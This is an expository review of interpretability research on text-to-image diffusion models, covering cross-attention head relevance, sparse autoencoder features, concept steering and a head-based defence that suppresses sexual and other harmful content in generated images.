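A cross-attention head is linked to the words of the prompt through its attention map, which records how much each image token draws on each word. A researcher can therefore read one word's influence in that head from a single column of the map. Individual weights have no such link, although zeroing weights can remove an object such as a parachute from a picture. Stable Diffusion v1 has 128 cross-attention heads, eight in each of 16 layers, and an experimenter can weaken each one separately.

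### Head relevance vectors

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 heads for 34 broad concepts, such as colour, animals, furniture, material and weather. They drew up the list with the language model GPT-4o, which also supplied ten example words per concept ("red" and "blue" for colour, for instance). They then generated 2,100 pictures from a wide mix of prompts. At each of the 50 denoising steps, they did the following in every head:

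1. Pick one example word at random for each of the 34 concepts, encode it and apply the head's key projection.
2. Match the 34 keys against the head's queries from the half-formed picture, with a softmax over the 34 words at each image position.
3. Average over the positions, which leaves one number per concept.
4. Add one to the count of the concept with the largest number.

The 34 words serve only as a probe and don't influence the picture. By the end, each head has 105,000 counts, divided among the concepts. If $c_{n,h}$ is the count for concept $n$ in head $h$, the relevance of the head is

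$$r_{n,h} = 128\,\frac{c_{n,h}}{\sum_{h'} c_{n,h'}}$$

The 128 values for one concept form its head relevance vector. They average 1, so a head with a value of 3 has three times the average share of that concept's counts.

Counting only the winner discards information, but if Park and colleagues had added up the softmax values instead, a few heads would have dominated every vector. This is because the matches between queries and keys are about eight times larger in some heads than in others before the softmax, which turns large values into near-certain choices. The normalisation makes every vector sum to 128, so a vector based on 4,000 wins looks as reliable as one based on 400,000. The scores also depend on which concepts compete, although adding a 35th, tableware, hardly changed the other vectors.

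### Weakening heads in order

To test the vectors, Park and colleagues multiplied a head's attention to the words of the prompt by −2 at every step. They did this to more and more heads, starting with the most relevant in one series and the least relevant in the other. For a copper object, the look of copper disappeared once they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had weakened 71.

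They repeated the test on nine concepts and tracked the CLIP similarity between the picture and the concept's word, using 30 to 150 pictures per measurement. The similarity fell faster when they started with the most relevant heads. For five of the nine concepts, the test words were not among those used to build the vectors, so the ranking also holds for new words.

As a control, Park and colleagues put the heads in three random orders. For each order, they measured the area between the two similarity curves, which is large if the order separates relevant heads from irrelevant ones. Over six concepts, the area averaged 10.1 for the relevance order and 0.6 for the random orders. But individual random orders varied widely, and one reached 5.9 for the concept "material", where the relevance order reached 6.6. The relevance order is clearly better than chance on average, but three random orders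 are too few to show that it is better for every concept.

A factor of −2 is also a stronger intervention than switching the head off, which corresponds to a factor of 0. In the two examples where Park and colleagues varied the factor, weakening worked well only when it was negative. Switching off the relevant heads may therefore leave much of the concept in place.

Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads, showed a similar but less concentrated pattern. When the most relevant heads were altered first, a sofa disappeared after 211 of them, or 16% of the total. When the least relevant heads were altered first, it survived until 711. For facial expressions, the order made no meaningful difference, although the model drew them correctly. Park and colleagues suspect that their ten example words were too broad, but it is also possible that no small group of heads controls facial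 expressions.

### Steering and reading attention maps

The relevance vectors can also steer image generation. To strengthen a concept, Park and colleagues multiply the attention to a chosen word in each head by that head's relevance. If the model tends to draw the wrong sense of the word, they multiply instead by twice the vector of the intended concept minus the vector of the unwanted one. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to draw the plant when given "A vase in lavender color", so they favour the colour heads over the plant heads for the word "lavender". On ten such prompts with ten starting noises each, human raters found the wrong sense in 63.0% of ordinary pictures and 15.9% of steered ones. They chose prompts that the model often gets wrong, so these figures don't measure how often steering would help in general use.

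A second application concerns prompts that name several objects, one of which the model may leave out. Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method, counters this by adjusting the latent during generation until each named object receives enough attention. Weighting its attention maps by head relevance raised its similarity scores by a relative 2.3% to 6.3% on prompts for two animals, with or without colours. The largest gain was from 0.705 to 0.749, in the similarity between the prompt and an automatic caption of the picture. The scores don't measure how many more pictures contained both animals.

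Head relevance can also be used to choose which attention maps to average. DAAM, the usual method for showing where a word acts in a picture, averages the word's attention maps over all heads and steps. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. They compared the maps with outlines from a segmentation model on 100 pictures of animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4, dividing the overlap between the two regions by their union. At the best threshold, the score was 0.777 for the selected heads, 0.754 for all heads and 0.665 for the 30 least relevant heads.

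The advantage over using every head is small and depends on the number selected. With 20 heads, the score was below DAAM's at every threshold, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same 100 pictures. A single, more striking example suggests that different heads picked up different senses of one word. For a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The maps for "mouse" from the animal heads covered only the animal, while those from the electronics heads covered only the device.

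### Attention head sensitivity in FLUX.1

For FLUX.1, Zhang and colleagues score each head directly on the concept's word in the prompt. Let $A^{xc}_k[i,t^*]$ be the attention that image token $i$ pays to the concept's token $t^*$ in head $k$. The head's sensitivity is

$$S_k(t^*) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k} A^{xc}_k[i,t^*]$$

where $\Omega_k$ contains the 5% of image positions with the highest attention to the word, about 51 of 1,024. The restriction matters because objects often fill only part of a picture. Suppose a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.4 at the 51 positions where the dog is and 0.001 everywhere else. The mean over all positions is only 0.02, the same as for a head that gives the word 0.02 everywhere. The mean over the top 5% is 0.4 for the first head and 0.02 for the second.

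Zhang and colleagues measured the sensitivity of attention heads in FLUX.1-dev on 1,500 prompts, 15 for each of 100 object classes. On average, the top 5% of heads (68 of 1,368) accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity, so the average head in that group was almost 70 times as sensitive as the average head outside it. For the word "nude", most of the sensitive heads were in the 6th to 27th of the model's 57 blocks.

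Because the ranking is redone for each prompt, this figure shows only that attention to a word is concentrated. It would be just as high if the same 68 heads attended to every object's name. To test whether the pattern depends on the concept, Zhang and colleagues combined all 1,368 sensitivities for a word into a list they call an attention head vector. They used two thirds of the 1,500 vectors as labelled references and gave each remaining vector the class of its nearest reference. This was correct in 98.7% of cases, compared with 1% for guessing, so the pattern does differ between classes.

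It may, however, identify the word rather than the visual concept. Every prompt for a class contains the class's name, and the text encoder already maps different names to different vectors. Zhang and colleagues also built their stored vectors from these prompts with a single random seed, which makes vectors within a class more alike. A harder test would include pictures of dogs generated from prompts that never use the word "dog".

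The same experiment also counts against reading "few heads" too narrowly. The 24 sensitivities from the best single block identified the class in 90.2% of cases, while those from several other blocks did so in fewer than 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different blocks capture complementary aspects of a concept, and their method uses the full vector. A shorter vector would lose some accuracy anyway, but heads outside any one block clearly add information.

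### Detecting and suppressing risky words

The method needs no retraining. It works on the prompt's tokens during generation, using two stored sets of attention head vectors. The safe set contains an average vector for each of the 100 object classes. The risky set depends on the task, and for sexual content it is a single vector averaged over ten prompts.

A preliminary pass through the network gives each token of the new prompt its own vector $v$. During denoising, the method updates the entries for each block as the network reaches it, mixing 20% of the new measurement with 80% of the old. It then computes a risk score for the token in every head:

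$$\Phi_k = \max_i\Big[\cos(v, r_i) - \beta_{i,k}\,\max_j \cos(v, s_j)\Big]$$

Here $r_i$ and $s_j$ are the stored risky and safe vectors, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The factor $\beta_{i,k}$ is 1 in most heads. In a head that is more sensitive to risky concept $i$ than to the average safe concept, it is 1 minus the difference in sensitivity, so similarity to a safe concept counts for less there. If $\Phi_k$ is positive, the method subtracts $50\,\Phi_k$ from the token's attention scores before the softmax; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The method applies this suppression only during the earlier, noisier part of denoising.

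Suppose a token's vector has a similarity of 0.80 to the risky vector and 0.82 to the nearest safe one. In an ordinary head, the score is −0.02, so the method changes nothing. In a sensitive head with $\beta = 0.9$, the score is $0.80 - 0.9 \times 0.82 = 0.062$. The method then subtracts 3.1, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by $e^{-3.1}$, or about 0.045. A token that is closer to a safe vector than to the risky one can therefore lose most of its influence in the heads most associated with the risk.

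### How much risky content remains

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 sexually explicit prompts. They report a risk ratio, which is the amount of risky content the detector finds with a defence as a percentage of the amount it finds without one. The ratio was 45.9% for the method and 61.3% for EraseAnything, the best competing method. It was 66.7% for UCE and 94.6% for ESD, both of which were designed for U-Nets.

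They define the ratio in terms of images, but the figures for separate body regions add up to the total, so it must count detected regions:

| Detected region | No defence | EraseAnything | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 40.5 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Buttocks | 15.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Belly | 25.2 | 25.2 | 17.1 |
| Armpits | 18.0 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Feet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 61.3 | 45.9 |

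More than half of the remaining 45.9% is bellies and armpits, which many viewers would not call sexual. Bellies also account for about half of the lead over EraseAnything. The new method is still better on breasts and buttocks together, where it leaves 39% of the original detections and EraseAnything leaves 48%, but the totals overstate its lead.

Human ratings were consistent with this result. Three annotators rated the pictures from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (explicit), with 2 meaning mildly suggestive and 3 meaning partial nudity or noticeable sexual implication. The average rating was 3.70 for the undefended pictures, 2.84 for EraseAnything and 2.39 for the new method. On Qwen-Image, another transformer-based generator, the new method reduced the risk ratio to 38.0%, but Zhang and colleagues did not test competing methods on that model.

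The lead is much wider on 1,000 prompts for other harmful content. The method left 33.4% of blood, 52.3% of horror, 35.2% of weapons and 22.7% of drug content, while no rival method reduced any of the four below 75%. Most of the rivals were designed for U-Nets, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them to FLUX.1. The method also struck the best balance between suppressing one painter's style and preserving four others, but this comparison is less convincing because the stored vector for each painter came from the same 20 prompts used for the test.

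The defence against sexual content changes harmless pictures only a little. On 1,000 ordinary captions, it lowered the CLIP score from 30.96 to 30.84, with an FID of 22.16 and an LPIPS of 0.07 relative to the undefended pictures. Defending against all four kinds of harmful content changes them more, with a CLIP score of 30.46, an FID of 28.56 and an LPIPS of 0.12. People rated the similarity of harmless pictures before and after the sexual-content defence at 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for EraseAnything. The 3.52 rating suggests that the changes are easier to see than you would expect from an LPIPS of 0.07. With the defence, generating a picture takes 8.2 seconds instead of 5.8.

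Zhang and colleagues also used four public sets of adversarial prompts designed to get sexual content past a defence. The table gives the percentage of risky content that remained.

| Defence | I2P | RAB | MMA | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40.9 | 69.2 | 28.3 | 59.1 |
| Best of six rivals | 50.7 | 97.3 | 36.1 | 61.8 |
| Keyword filter | 97.1 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 |

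The method beats all six competing methods on every set, though by under three points on UnlearnDiff. A plain keyword filter does much better on RAB but removes almost nothing on the other three sets. Its listed words must therefore seldom occur in those three, yet the method still removed between 41% and 72% of the risky content there. The attention head vectors must therefore do more than identify words; they must also capture something about how the model uses a word in context.

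### Whether the heads compute the concept

The evidence that a few heads control a concept comes from a different experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues set the attention from image tokens to the concept's word to zero in selected heads of FLUX.1-dev. Doing this in the 5% most sensitive heads removed the nudity completely. The picture was still unsafe when they did it in the 99% least sensitive heads, so the remaining 1%, about 14 heads, were enough to produce the concept.

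They show this with sample pictures for one concept, "nude", and report neither the number of prompts nor a success rate. This is weak evidence for the general claim that a sparse subset of heads controls the generation of specific concepts. With the defence, which is closer to ordinary use, a risk ratio of 45.9% remains on 100 prompts. The two results are compatible, because in the demonstration the experimenters know which word to cut and remove its weight entirely, while the defence has to find the risky words itself, only reduces their weight, and stops partway through denoising. When Zhang and colleagues made the suppression six times as strong, the risk ratio fell to 29.7%, with more damage to harmless pictures. They demonstrated complete removal only under the easier conditions.

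Even if the result held for every concept, it would leave open what the heads do. The experiment deletes what the image tokens take from the concept's word in each selected head. The text encoder and earlier blocks have already computed that information, and later layers turn it into shapes and textures. Because the selected heads have the largest weights on the word, deleting those weights necessarily blocks most of the information that passes directly from the word to the image. The experiment therefore shows where that information enters the image, but not that the same heads compute what nudity looks like. A method that scores only heads also can't show whether other components matter more, and in some comparisons early MLP sublayers outrank heads.

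The defence's results are some evidence that treating heads differently helps. With $\beta$ fixed at 1 in every head, even the strongest suppression left 56.8%, worse than the 45.9% left at standard strength when $\beta$ varied between heads. But lowering $\beta$ can only raise a risk score, so it also makes the method act on words it would otherwise ignore. Assigning the same $\beta$ values to randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain comes from picking the right heads.

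In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that some heads do more than pass on a word. They choose heads by each head's effect on the picture, without looking at its attention to any word. In an extra pass through the network, they replace a head's attention map with the identity matrix, so that each token attends only to itself. They push the normal prediction away from this impaired one, which exaggerates the head's contribution. To find heads for a style, they run five rounds of search. In each round, they try this on every head and add the three that most improve an automatic score to those already kept.

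In Stable Diffusion 3, each layer supplied less than 12% of the selected heads. For some styles, including line art and cubist abstraction, the heads pushed the picture toward the style even when the prompt was empty. For a psychedelic style, the effect faded without the style's description. Ahn and colleagues show this only with sample pictures. The identity matrix also cuts the attention between image tokens, which may be where the style comes from. Ranking heads by their attention to a word could miss such heads.

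The number of heads that matter also depends on the behavior being explained. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) studied prompts such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion draws the castle and leaves out the coaster. They made one head at a time spread its attention almost evenly over the prompt and checked whether changing any single head could correct the image. For comparison, they did the same with prompts that make the model reproduce a training image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing one head was enough to stop the copying for 388 of 500 prompts (77.6%), but it restored the balance between the two concepts for only 136 of 300 (45.3%). On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it restored the balance for 12.0%.

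Flattening two or three heads together stopped more of the copying, but on the two-concept prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it mainly spoiled the pictures. Jeong and Lee conclude that one concept's dominance over another depends on many heads. They tried only ten random pairs and ten random triplets per layer, so they could have missed a small, specific group of heads.

Their attention measurements raise a more direct problem for ranking heads by attention. At the first denoising step, attention to the dominant word peaked in cross-attention layers 8 to 10 of 16, but the heads whose ablation restored the missing concept were mostly in layers 1 to 6. The two sets of layers should have overlapped if the layers that attend most to a word also determined its effect.

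## The view that concepts are sparse features of the activations

When Stable Diffusion drops one of two concepts in a prompt, often no single attention head can restore it. Zeroing the weights for one painter's style can also affect another's. Both results make sense if a concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron belongs to many patterns. Researchers would then score directions in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They look for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

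### More concepts than neurons

Individual neurons in deep networks often respond to unrelated concepts, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, call the polysemanticity problem. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, explain it by superposition. A layer with $d$ neurons can have only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. For small $\varepsilon$, there are at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are no larger than $\varepsilon$. Activations in the generator they study have 1,280 dimensions, so $\varepsilon = 0.3$ gives at least about 1.8 million directions.

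A network can represent many more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap slightly, so features interfere, but the interference stays small as long as only a few features are active at once. This is plausible for images, since any one patch contains very little of what a generator can draw.

If layers work this way, a neuron's score mixes the effects of every feature that uses that neuron. An attention head's score has the same problem, because the head's output is also a list of numbers that can carry several features at once.

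### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation $h$ into a list $s$ with one entry per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

Each column $f_i$ of the decoder matrix is the decoder direction of one feature, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstructed activation when it fires. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder matrix, and the two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entries to zero. The number of features is usually several times the length of $h$.

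Training lowers the squared error $\lVert h - h'\rVert^2$. Surkov and colleagues add a smaller term that makes long-inactive features help with the reconstruction, so that they don't stay inactive. SAEs without TopK instead add a penalty $\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$, which discourages having many features on. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent.

Suppose an activation has three neurons and the dictionary has four features, with $k=2$. For simplicity, let the offsets be zero and let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each decoder direction. A patch of red dress produces the activation (3, 4, 6).

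| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| dress | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| wood | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 6 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 6), which is the original activation. "Grass" gets an output of 4 only because its direction overlaps with "red", and TopK removes that output. The second neuron alone couldn't distinguish this patch from a patch of grass with the activation (0, 4, 0), because its value is 4 in both.

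The encoder in this example overestimates feature strengths when overlapping features are active together. A patch that is both red and grassy, each at strength 5, has the activation (3, 9, 0). The encoder then assigns both features a strength of 9 instead of 5, so the decoder's output is too large. A trained encoder can correct some of this error because its weights don't have to match the decoder's.

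### Features in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 cross-attention transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the four whose removal changed the images most. They fed each SAE the block's update, meaning its output minus its input, at every position of a 16 by 16 grid. One-step generations from 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors per block, and each SAE had 5,120 features.

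To find out what a feature stood for, they looked at the pictures in which it was most active. For block down.2.1, they also had GPT-4o write captions from pictures with the feature off, partly on and fully on. Some captions are precise, such as the one for glasses and sunglasses, but others are vague, like one about "containment or organized enclosure". The captions for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory because the features in those blocks had subtler effects.

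They measured how specific a feature is by the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate it. Across the four blocks, this average was 0.70 to 0.76 for features and 0.65 to 0.67 for neurons. Random pairs of pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. Features were thus more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly in the mid.0 block.

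The researchers also used the captions to check whether features fire when they should. For each feature in down.2.1, they generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its caption. On average, the feature was active in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. The inactive 40% may be due to poor captions or pictures that didn't follow their prompts, as well as to the features themselves.

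### Steering by a feature

To steer with feature $i$, an experimenter adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations at chosen positions $p$:

$$h_p \leftarrow h_p + a_p\, f_i$$

This happens at every denoising step or over a chosen range of steps. A positive $a_p$ adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it. The original activation stays in place, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so only the added direction changes the picture.

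Stable Diffusion XL runs a prompted and an unprompted pass under classifier-free guidance. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both, the two effects worked against each other and no tiger texture appeared. Adding the feature to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted one worked best.

Steering also suggested that the blocks have different roles. Features in down.2.1 changed the composition of the whole picture, those in up.0.0 changed local details, and those in up.0.1 changed colour, texture and style. Strongly suppressing a feature in up.0.1 altered pixels where the feature was active almost five times as much as pixels elsewhere, while in down.2.1 the ratio was about 1.3. The role of mid.0 remained unclear.

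RIEBench is a quantitative test that transfers features between two generations that start from the same noise. The prompts differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" in place of "bunny". A segmentation model outlines the animal in each picture. The experimenters rank the features inside the outlines by how much more active they are for the pig, add the top features to the bunny's generation and subtract the features that mark the bunny. They compare this with transferring neurons and with transferring the entire update inside the outline. The test covers nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 hand-checked examples each.

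For a given amount of change to the picture, SAE features brought it closer to the edited prompt than either alternative in every category except deleting an object. In the deletion example shown, the object tended to move elsewhere. But transferring the whole update was also highly effective, and the SAE results approached it as more features were transferred. The best SAEs had 160 features active at each position, so a transfer can involve many features. The main advantage of features is that they allow smaller, more selective changes.

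### A larger model and a cheaper dictionary

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1-schnell. Most of their work concerns layer 18 of the double-stream blocks, about halfway through the model's parameters. Their main dictionary had 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active per image token. They trained on activations from the first pass through the network, when the image is still pure noise.

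In their first attempts, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active, although the SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance in the activations. This seems to be because a few dozen directions account for most of that variance, so the SAEs used their few working features on them. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

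They compared SAEs with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary in minutes. The dictionary consists of real activations, each added because the existing entries reconstructed it too poorly. Instead of a trained encoder, ITDA uses a search procedure to pick the entries that best reconstruct an activation. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs.

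Interpretability was scored with the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which explained each feature from pictures with the feature's active regions painted blue. In a separate call, it judged whether single pictures fitted the explanation. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally and mostly above MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Inspection by hand showed a difference not reflected in the scores, with ITDA entries tending to encode colours, textures and regions, and SAE features more often encoding objects such as hats and faces.

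Steering with a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature at this depth has little effect unless earlier layers have built something related to it. They steered during only the first five of seven steps, because steering during all seven left visible artifacts. Subtracting a feature removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts. They illustrate these results with sample pictures and give no success rates.

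Surkov and colleagues also steered FLUX.1 with a smaller dictionary from layer 18, which had 12,288 features, 20 of them active at a time. They added the direction to the output of every layer from layer 18 onward. This is a stronger intervention than adding it at one layer, so their sample pictures don't contradict the limits that Shabalin and colleagues found.

Both teams placed their SAEs inside the denoising network, whereas Olson and colleagues placed theirs on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Steering there changes the encoded prompt that the denoising network receives, so it can change the picture without revealing how that network represents the concept.

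### Retrieving a feature with words

A dictionary of thousands of unlabelled features is useful for steering only if someone can find the right one. RIEBench finds features by comparing two generations, so it needs a picture of the desired result. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves a single feature from a short text query such as "red dress", without captions or a target picture.

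They prepare an index once for each dictionary:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and record every feature's activation at each image token.
2. For each feature, find its strongest token in every picture and keep the 64 pictures where that activation is highest. Drop the feature if it is active in fewer than 64 pictures.
3. Cut out a small patch around the strongest token in each of those pictures and embed it with SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, places pictures and texts in one shared space.
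4. Average the 64 embeddings, giving more weight to patches with higher activations, and scale the result to length one.

The result is the feature's visual centroid $v_i$. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation at patch $P_{ij}$, $E$ is the image encoder and $\nu$ scales a vector to length one, then

$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E(P_{ij})\big)\Big)$$

Direct retrieval embeds the query as $t(q)$ and selects the feature whose centroid has the largest dot product with it. For "red dress", this often favours a feature for dresses in general, because much of the query's embedding concerns the dress. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the embedding of a reference text, here "dress":

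$$r = \nu\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big)$$

In a simplified space with one axis for "dress" and one for "red", let "dress" be (1, 0) and "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6). One feature responds to dresses of any colour and has the centroid (0.96, 0.28). Another responds to red cloth and has the centroid (0.28, 0.96). Direct retrieval scores these features 0.94 and 0.80, so it selects the general dress feature. The contrastive query, (−0.32, 0.95), scores them −0.04 and 0.82, so it selects the red cloth feature.

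If the source prompt already specifies a competing attribute, the reference describes that attribute. For example, to make a closed rose bloom, the query is "rose in full bloom" and the reference is "rose bud".

Once retrieval has picked feature $i$, D-Scope takes its decoder direction, scaled to length one ($\hat u_i$), and adds it to the activations at every denoising step $t$:

$$h_{t,p} \leftarrow h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u_i$$

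The mask $M_p$ is 1 for image tokens on the target object and 0 elsewhere. The segmentation model SAM 3 produces it from the unsteered picture. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$, so a strength of $\rho = 0.3$ adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same. The mask limits where the direction is added, but later attention layers can still carry its effects to the rest of the picture.

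### What a single feature achieves

Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The concepts cover colours, materials, textures or patterns, local appearance (such as curly hair) and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). Half of the contexts leave the attribute unspecified, and the other half specify a competing one.

The experiments used two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and the multi-step SANA model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. Each one-step model had 15 dictionaries of 18,432 features, trained on layer 14, and the multi-step model reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

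The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the target object. Change outside the mask is the LPIPS distance from the unsteered picture. For comparison, the researchers built a dense direction for each case. They generated pictures from the source prompt and an edited prompt, then took the difference between their average activations over the object. This direction can use every neuron and requires a picture of the desired result. All values in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

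| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, direct retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Gain, contrastive retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Gain, contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Gain, dense direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Best dictionary's gain as a share of the dense direction's | 86% | 78% | 86% |

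A single retrieved feature reaches up to 86% of the dense direction's gain without a target picture. Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval for every dictionary on all three models. Colours and textures were easier to change than local state or geometry.

These gains describe the best case for steering. For every case and starting noise, the researchers tried ten strengths and reported the highest gain, which a user could match only by doing the same search. Picking the best of ten also inflates each result somewhat by chance. They tuned the dense direction the same way, so the comparison is fair, but adding the same amount to both gains moves their ratio toward 100%. If chance added 5 to true gains of 20 and 30, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction scored higher than a picture generated directly from the edited prompt (38.8 against 37.9), which had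 no strength to tune.

SigLIP 2 retrieves the feature, chooses the strength and scores the result. A feature that scores well only because of a quirk in SigLIP 2 would therefore pass at every stage. Human ratings or a different model as judge would give a more independent measure. Steering with random directions would show how much of the gain comes from the search over strengths alone.

A larger gain did not reliably mean less change outside the mask. Switching from direct to contrastive retrieval reduced the outside change for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt and 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, but increased it for all 15 on the multi-step SANA. In one example, doubling the strength $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 almost doubled the outside change without increasing the gain. Because the researchers chose strengths only for the gain, the benchmark may understate how local steering could be at a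 slightly lower gain.

Changing a single feature can also weaken a style. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues reversed and rescaled one style feature wherever its activation passed a threshold. They chose the dictionary that worked best while leaving other styles and objects at least 90% recognisable. With that dictionary, a classifier no longer recognised the target style in 53.8% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Using a different style's feature instead gave 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect depends on picking the right feature. It also depends on the model, since the change had a strong effect on the mosaic style on SANA-Sprint and a weak one on Nitro-1-PixArt, while the reverse was true of a neon style.

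### Good reconstruction with few working features

The main objection to this approach is that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, which they can do well without producing a usable set of concepts. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on their two one-step models, covering five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the input. A TopK SAE on layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features, about 280 of 18,432, had been active in the last 256,000 tokens of training. The researchers sampled 184 of its features and found only one that was active in enough images for them to tell what it responded to.

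The dead features in FLUX.1 suggest how this can happen. If a few directions hold almost all the variance, an SAE can reconstruct them with a few hundred features and leave out the rest. The difference between silk and denim might lie in the remaining 0.03% of the variance. In each of 30 matched comparisons, the SAE on layer 26 explained less variance than the one on layer 2 but used more of its features. Judging dictionaries by reconstruction alone would therefore favour the layers where most of the dictionary is unused.

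The extreme case comes from layer 2, where the researchers did no steering, so it doesn't show directly that such a dictionary steers badly. At layer 14, where they did steer, the evidence is mixed. On each model, the three weakest dictionaries were also the three with the fewest retrievable features. Centering, which initialises the SAE's offset at the average activation, increased the number of retrievable features. It improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons for the two kinds of SAE that had few such features before centering.

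But more features did not always help. On Nitro-1-PixArt, a dictionary with 373 retrievable features reached a gain of 16.2 with contrastive retrieval, while one with 18,173 reached only 17.7. A dictionary with about 1,600 tied for the best result, at 22.6. Excluding the three weakest dictionaries, larger ones tended to steer slightly worse on this model. Neither the variance explained nor the number of working features can replace a steering test.

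### Responding to a concept and producing it

A feature with a clear meaning may not steer the output toward that meaning. The encoder determines when the feature fires, the decoder direction determines what it adds, and later layers determine how that addition affects the output. D-Scope's visual centroid comes entirely from pictures that make the feature fire, so it describes only what the feature responds to. As Xu and colleagues note, Arad and colleagues distinguished what a feature responds to from how it affects the output in language models, and found that choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering.

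Image generators show signs of the same gap. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features of up.0.0. Six had the expected effect when turned up or down, but three did not, including one that responds to pavilions. Most features in mid.0 had a recognisable meaning, such as the lower right part of a face, yet steering with them changed the pictures only subtly. A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt, as with the anime feature in FLUX.1, which changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

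A feature can still be useful as a detector. On SANA-Sprint, Xu and colleagues chose one feature by its association with human labels for nudity. They tested it on 118 new pictures, and in 98% of pairs of one picture with nudity and one without, it ranked the one with nudity higher. That makes it a promising filter, but the test doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to generate nudity.

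Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared insertion and removal directly, using the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained for down.2.1. His method ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on a concept than on other concepts. It then keeps the smallest set that lets a linear classifier separate patches showing the object from the background almost as well as all the features do. For each of 20 objects, he used the same set to add and to remove the object, and compared it with the sets other selection methods chose.

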